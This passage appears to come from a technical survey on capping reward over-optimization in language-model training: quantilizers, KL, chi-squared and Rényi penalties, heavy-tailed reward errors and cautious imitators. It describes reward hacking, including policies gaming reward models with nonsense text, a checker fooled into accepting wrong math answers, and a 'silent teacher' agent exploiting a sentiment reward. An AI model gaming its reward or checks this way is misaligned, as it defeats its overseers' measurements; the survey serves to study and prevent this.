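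When the weights shrink by a constant factor at each step, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it usually has to randomize. Kosoy showed that linear programming can find such a policy in polynomial time, given the rules of the process and how the base policy behaves.

Quantilal control avoids compounding only if the states capture everything harmful. For the trading agent, a state would have to include the record of past decisions. Each long record would then be a separate state that the base policy almost never visits, and the ratios could be as large as before.

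### Quantilizers and language models

The encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* on the discussion website LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a rough version is easy to build with a language model as the base policy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) suggests prompting a model trained on human text to answer as a good person would, then drawing 1/q responses and returning the best.

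This is best-of-n with n = 1/q. We can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing N responses and picking one at random from the best m. The selector returns any given draw with probability at most 1/m, and a response y appears N·base(y) times on average, so its density ratio is at most N/m. The cost bound therefore holds exactly, even with few samples.

Jermyn doubts that quantilization is worth the computation it requires. A hundred samples provide only 6.6 bits of selection, and a million provide 20, so a larger model may be a better use of the computation. Lowering q makes the system more capable by moving it toward responses that the base policy rarely gives, but this also weakens the guarantee. A reply to the post proposed training a second model on the selected responses to avoid repeated sampling. As in Carey's experiments, the trained network would then not be guaranteed to stay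 within the cap.

Fine-tuning can similarly cap the density ratio between its target distribution and the base policy. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains language models on a response's percentile among the base policy's responses instead of its raw reward. Without ties, these percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1, so the Gibbs distribution's largest density ratio is about 1/β when β is small. With β = 0.01, the largest ratio is about 100 and the KL divergence is about 3.6 nats, both close to the values for best-of-100. The percentiles are accurate only if the samples used to estimate them represent the base policy faithfully. In early experiments, sampling more conservatively made the reference rewards less varied and the trained models worse.

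*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the cap by measuring a loss. It starts from a policy known to be safe enough and a second policy trained for performance. The deployed policy gives each action the smaller of its probability under the trained policy and a multiple of its probability under the safe one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The procedure raises the multiple step by step and stops before the estimated loss, including an allowance for the next, unseen case, exceeds the user's tolerance.

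Picking the boldest policy that still looks safe introduces selection bias. Prinster and colleagues prove that the true average loss exceeds the tolerance by at most an amount that depends on how much replacing one data point would change the chosen multiple. The proof requires exact weights for the past data, but their experiments use approximate ones.

They tested the method on a synthetic imitation of protein design, in which a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Without a cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon passed 80%. With the cap, it followed the tolerance the user set. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

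Measuring the cost lets the designer depart further from the safe policy than the worst-case bound would allow. If 5% of the safe policy's proposals are infeasible, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees only that the rate is at most 50%, whereas data may show that it stays near 5%. The measured guarantee covers only recorded costs, while Taylor's guarantee also covers costs nobody has thought of, as long as they are rare or small under the safe policy.

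## Which errors does a KL charge fail to cover?

A KL charge can be far too small for an error that is very rare under the base policy and very large when it happens. Suppose a base policy deletes a customer's records once in a trillion responses, and fine-tuning raises the probability to 1%. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.22 nats.

If deletions cause an average loss of k per response under the base policy, they cause an average loss of 10¹⁰k afterwards, because deletion has become ten billion times more likely. But the KL divergence uses only the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 23, and averages it over responses, 99% of which are harmless.

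The inequality for fixed reward errors still holds here. If each deletion produces an error of c, the best λ gives a limit of 0.01c, which equals the new average error. But to calculate this limit, the designer has to know the average of exp(λe) under the base policy, where e is the error. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 0.13c, although the error's standard deviation is only a millionth of c. Someone who estimated σ from a million ordinary responses would almost certainly see no deletions and set σ to zero.

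The PAC-Bayes bound for sampling error avoids this problem by requiring rewards between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma then limits the average of the exponential for any distribution.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

For some errors, no finite σ works. An error e is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, which makes the average of exp(λe) infinite for every positive λ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can then fail completely. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, there are policies with an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the base policy as small as we like.

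The construction raises the probability of a reward above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Responses above the threshold then add at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/p), where p is the base policy's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and c is 100. The first row has the same probabilities as the deletion example.

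| Threshold t | Base probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 | 150 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.003 | 150 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001% | 0.00004 | 150 |

If the tail probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising the average by 150 would take at least 145 nats.

The theorem applies to language models because a response's reward depends only on the finished text, and it holds even if the error depends on the true value. If true values are light-tailed, their average returns to the base policy's level as the divergence shrinks, so all the gain in reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

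Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value are much less harmful. The Gibbs weight exp(λ(value + error)) splits into a factor for the value and a factor for the error, so the true value rises exactly as it would without error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. They state this for all light-tailed errors, but it requires the average of exp(λ · error) to be finite for every λ. If errors are exponential with mean 1 and true values are exponential with mean 0.5, the average true value stays below 1, while the average error grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

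It also matters whether the error is independent of the true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation 2 for responses with true values between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every true value, but selecting for ever higher rewards never raises the average true value above 1, because nearly all the highest rewards go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they think some kind of dependence explains the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

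Selection from a finite list can fail in the same way. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a selector that takes the top scorer of M candidates with probability 1/ln M and otherwise picks at random. If each candidate's noise exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), going from a thousand candidates to a billion raises the mutual information only from 0.59 to 0.81 nats, but raises the selection bias from 8 to 22. Russo and Zou's formula, with σ set to the noise's standard deviation, gives 4.9 and 5.7 for the bias.

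### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's rewards looked approximately Gaussian, as did the larger model's rewards on the Llama texts, but the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

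They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found would be a poor way to exploit the reward model, because it was so unlikely under the chat model that using it in 1% of responses would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, a search can't cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

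Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but found heavier tails under attack. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against a frozen reward model that saw the response's tokens but not the prompt. Earlier work had shown that such attacks can find nonsense text with very high rewards. With a KL penalty, the trained policy's rewards developed a much heavier right tail than a Gaussian's, and its score from a second reward model rose and then fell. A designer therefore can't rule out extreme rewards by looking at ordinary responses, though the experiment doesn't establish that rewards are heavy-tailed under the base policy, which is what the theorem assumes.

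### Sampling error and systematic error

A PAC-Bayes bound covers only sampling error. If the measurement itself is wrong, the bound certifies the wrong quantity.

Suppose a program checks answers to mathematics problems, and 2% of the base policy's answers contain a trick that makes the program accept a wrong answer. Training produces a policy that always uses the trick. With a million training problems and a KL divergence over weights of 5,000 nats, the bound guarantees that the program will accept at least 95% of the policy's answers to new problems. The guarantee is correct, but the policy solves none of the problems. Ten million training problems would raise the guaranteed acceptance rate to 98%, but accuracy would still be zero.

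A learned reward model's errors can start as sampling error, because people label only a finite number of responses. More labels reduce these errors, but mostly for the kinds of responses that people labelled.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that over-optimization happens partly because existing algorithms use such data badly. The KL penalty in these algorithms doesn't track how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy.

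### Other averages of the density ratio

Let w be a response's density ratio. The KL divergence averages ln w under the new policy, and other penalties limit averages that give more weight to large ratios. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is

D = ln(average of w^(α−1) under the new policy)/(α − 1).

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. The table compares the policy that deletes records, best-of-1,000, and a Gibbs policy for Gaussian scores with the same KL divergence as best-of-1,000.

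| Divergence | Deletes records in 1% of responses | Best-of-1,000 | Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.22 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Order 2 (chi-squared) | 18.4 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| Order 4 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 23.6 |
| Log of the largest ratio | 23.0 | 6.9 | unlimited |

By KL divergence, the policy that deletes records is the smallest departure of the three. By chi-squared divergence, it is the largest.

Hölder's inequality shows what each order requires of the errors. With s = α/(α − 1),

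average error under the new policy ≤ exp(D/s) × (average of |error|ˢ under base)^(1/s).

A chi-squared limit works if the error has a finite mean square, which gives the coverage factor of Tang, Chen and He. A cap on the largest probability ratio requires only a finite average error, as in the quantilizer's k/q bound. Rényi limits of order close to 1 require very high powers of the error to have finite averages. If the probability that the error exceeds t falls as 1/t³, any order above 1.5 limits the reward gain, but an order of 1.2 allows unlimited gains, as KL does.

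With rewards between 0 and R, Huang and colleagues show that adding a chi-squared penalty keeps the density ratio w below roughly 1 + R/β, whereas a KL penalty alone allows about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. They apply the penalty to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. To do this, they replace ln w in DPO's formula with w + ln w.

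In one of their examples, a safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a base probability of one half. Two rare responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled comparisons. The remaining responses are worthless. The comparisons may well include neither rare response, in which case the learner may mistake the bad one for the good one.

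If that happens with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-regularized policy gives the bad response 96% of the time. With the chi-squared penalty added, the policy gives it 0.5% of the time and earns 0.497. A stronger KL penalty, with β = 0.145, would recover most of the loss and earn 0.47. Huang and colleagues describe a more complicated example in which no value of β works for DPO.

They prove that their method can compete with any policy the base policy covers well. The number of comparisons it needs grows with that policy's average density ratio, while for DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the best regularized policy, and its constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β also depends on quantities the designer doesn't know.

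Zhao and colleagues found another advantage of chi-squared and similar penalties. With these penalties, the number of examples needed to maximize the penalized objective does not grow with the density ratio, whereas with KL it must. But the penalized objective already discourages policies with large ratios, so we can conclude little from this result about how fast the learner approaches the highest true reward.

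A chi-squared penalty makes it harder to reach excellent responses that the base policy rarely gives. Suppose one response in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. With β = 0.01, the KL-regularized policy gives the excellent response almost every time. With a chi-squared penalty of β/2 × χ², the policy gives it about 10% of the time.

The chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee when the learned reward is merely correlated with the true one. Measure both in standard deviations under the base policy, and let their correlation be r. The learned reward is then r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

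rise in true reward ≥ (rise in learned reward − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

For Gaussian learned rewards and r = 0.8, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 is guaranteed to gain at least 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. At q = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is slightly below zero.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty on how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there can improve true reward. In several simulated environments with exploitable rewards, penalizing these frequencies gave higher true rewards than penalizing changes in the action probabilities. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

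For errors whose tails fall like exp(−tᶿ), Zhang and colleagues prove that the reward gain grows no faster than about D^(1/θ), where D is the Rényi divergence. For θ = 0.5 this is D², which grows much more slowly than the exponential bound from Hölder's inequality. They also made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, but with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it levelled off.

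All of these runs used β = 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. The experiment doesn't show how a KL penalty tuned for the same rewards would have performed.

**Maximum ratio.** Raising scores to a power doesn't change their ranking, so best-of-n and a quantilizer would have picked the same responses. They are still vulnerable to errors that change the ranking, though the cap limits the harm. Suppose true values are standard Gaussian, and one response in a thousand gets a bonus of 100 whatever its quality. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks responses with an average true value of 2.4. With q = 0.001, it picks only responses with the bonus, and the average is back to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for independent errors with much heavier tails than the true values.

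### A tighter charge for bounded errors

For errors between 0 and 1, the KL charge can be too large rather than too small. Moving 1% of the probability can raise the average of such an error by at most 0.01, but the KL charge for the 0.22 nats in the deletion example is 0.33.

*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to replace the KL divergence with a quantity that is roughly at most KL × TV. TV, the *total variation distance*, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. TV is never more than 1, so for large samples the new bound is at most a constant factor worse than the old one and can be much better. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with the chi-squared divergence were weaker in another way, because they grew with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ), which at δ = 0.001 is 1,000 instead of 6.9.

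With small samples, the new bound's constants can make it looser than the ordinary one. For a single winner among a million policies with 1,000 trials, its simplest form gives a margin of 0.60, compared with 0.102 for the ordinary bound. The new bound is tighter when a small part of the posterior is extremely concentrated. If 1% of the probability moves to a region of weights that becomes e^100,000 times likelier than it was under the prior, the KL divergence is 1,000 nats, and the margin is 0.35 with the new bound and 0.71 with the ordinary one.

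This refinement applies only to sampling error, so it doesn't detect a faulty reward.

### When the base policy is an imitation

All of these penalties measure departure from the base policy, so they give little protection against behavior that the base policy itself makes too likely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a serious weakness when the base policy is a learned imitation of people, because an agent can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people.

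Suppose people never take a certain action, and an imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence of the people's policy from the imitator's, which imitation training tries to minimize, is only 0.005 nats. A fine-tuned policy identical to the imitator's has zero divergence from the imitator's policy but infinite divergence from the people's.

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs behave exactly like a person until a particular event that has never happened, and then maximize the agent's reward. They fit the data as well as programs that never switch. If switching to reward maximization takes Δ extra bits to describe, the switching programs keep at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.

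An agent that follows the switching program after the event therefore has a density ratio of at most 2^Δ, so its KL divergence from the imitator over its entire future is at most Δ ln 2, or 69 nats for Δ = 100. The Occam bound uses the same arithmetic to give a short description a small charge, but here the policy with the small charge is one the designer wants to prevent.

More data about people helps very little. It rules out events that have already happened, but as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

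A different divergence wouldn't solve this problem. The density ratio is at most 2^Δ, so limits of about the same size on the chi-squared divergence, the Rényi divergence or the maximum ratio also permit the policy. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation would be worse. The best policy under that limit raises the probability of only the reward-maximizing actions, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

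**The silent teacher.** Another experiment tested part of the argument with the Mixtral language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base policy. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. The first few empty replies used most of the budget, after which the base model itself predicted silence. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. When the conversations were longer and the budget stayed the same, empty replies were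 at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise limiting the KL divergence of a whole conversation instead of the average per token.

A KL budget of 10 nats allows a policy that is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times rarer than ordinary conduct. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of a teacher repeatedly ignoring the student, but this is a guess about the data.

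Defenders of KL penalties can reply that the theorem proves a harmful policy exists within the budget, but training might not find it. They can add that no real language model is the idealized imitator, and that the experiment used a crude reward and produced a rude result rather than a dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to test the full theory. They say the experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning amplifies simple behaviour from an imitator, but leaves open whether the best ways to get reward are simple.

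The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator never takes it. The resulting probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

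If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A limit on the KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits the divergence from the person. The imitator has to ask for help less and less often, but nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble of ordinary models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

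### Reasons to keep the KL penalty

The KL penalty is easy to estimate, while a chi-squared penalty is much noisier because it averages the density ratio instead of its log. If each of a response's 500 tokens is 2% more likely under the new policy, the log ratio is 9.9 but the ratio is about 20,000, and a few such responses can dominate an estimate of the average ratio.

Bounding the reward of each response rules out catastrophic Goodhart because the rewards then have no heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its designer clipped very large gains and losses, the agent would ignore them. Applying a bounded function to the average reward instead doesn't help, because a policy could reach nearly the maximum with a tiny KL divergence by producing a few extreme errors.

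The heavy-tail theorem, like the one about imitators, doesn't establish which policy training will find. Kwa and colleagues point out that policies with a tiny divergence and a huge reward are only one family of high-scoring policies. Testing can also catch some policies in that family. If a policy deletes records in 1% of its responses, 300 test responses have a 95% chance of including a deletion, and a designer who sees one can stop training or go back to an earlier checkpoint. If it deletes records in one response in a million, the same chance requires three million test responses.

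Designers can also collect new preference labels on the policy's own responses as it changes. This corrects the reward model where the policy currently relies on it. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that such online methods reduce over-optimization, but say the labels are often too expensive.

A fixed base policy can hold back learning even when the reward is right. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with a KL penalty on only the roughly 10% of samples that the main reward model ranked much higher than two other reward models did. They also periodically replaced the base policy with a recent copy of the trained one. Together, these changes prevented the reward hacking they saw without a penalty and avoided the slow learning of a uniform KL penalty. This result fits Yu and colleagues' objection that penalties on the whole distribution are too conservative because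 they treat all unusual responses alike.

Replacing the base policy weakens the original limit. If the reward model stays the same and each round reaches its Gibbs optimum, m rounds with penalty β give the same result as one round with penalty β/m. Even so, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. The paper's own method, which penalizes large gradients during training, did better than a KL penalty in its language-model experiments.

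Another option is to build the caution into the reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives the general form of this cautious reward as −β·ln(average of exp(−r/β)), averaging over the plausible values r of a response's reward. If a response has a 99% chance of a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of −10, its mean reward is 0.89, but its cautious reward with β = 1 is −5.4. Computing the cautious reward requires a reward model that predicts a distribution instead of a single number.

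In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model. After further training made the reward model pessimistic about unfamiliar responses, policies did better without the penalty.
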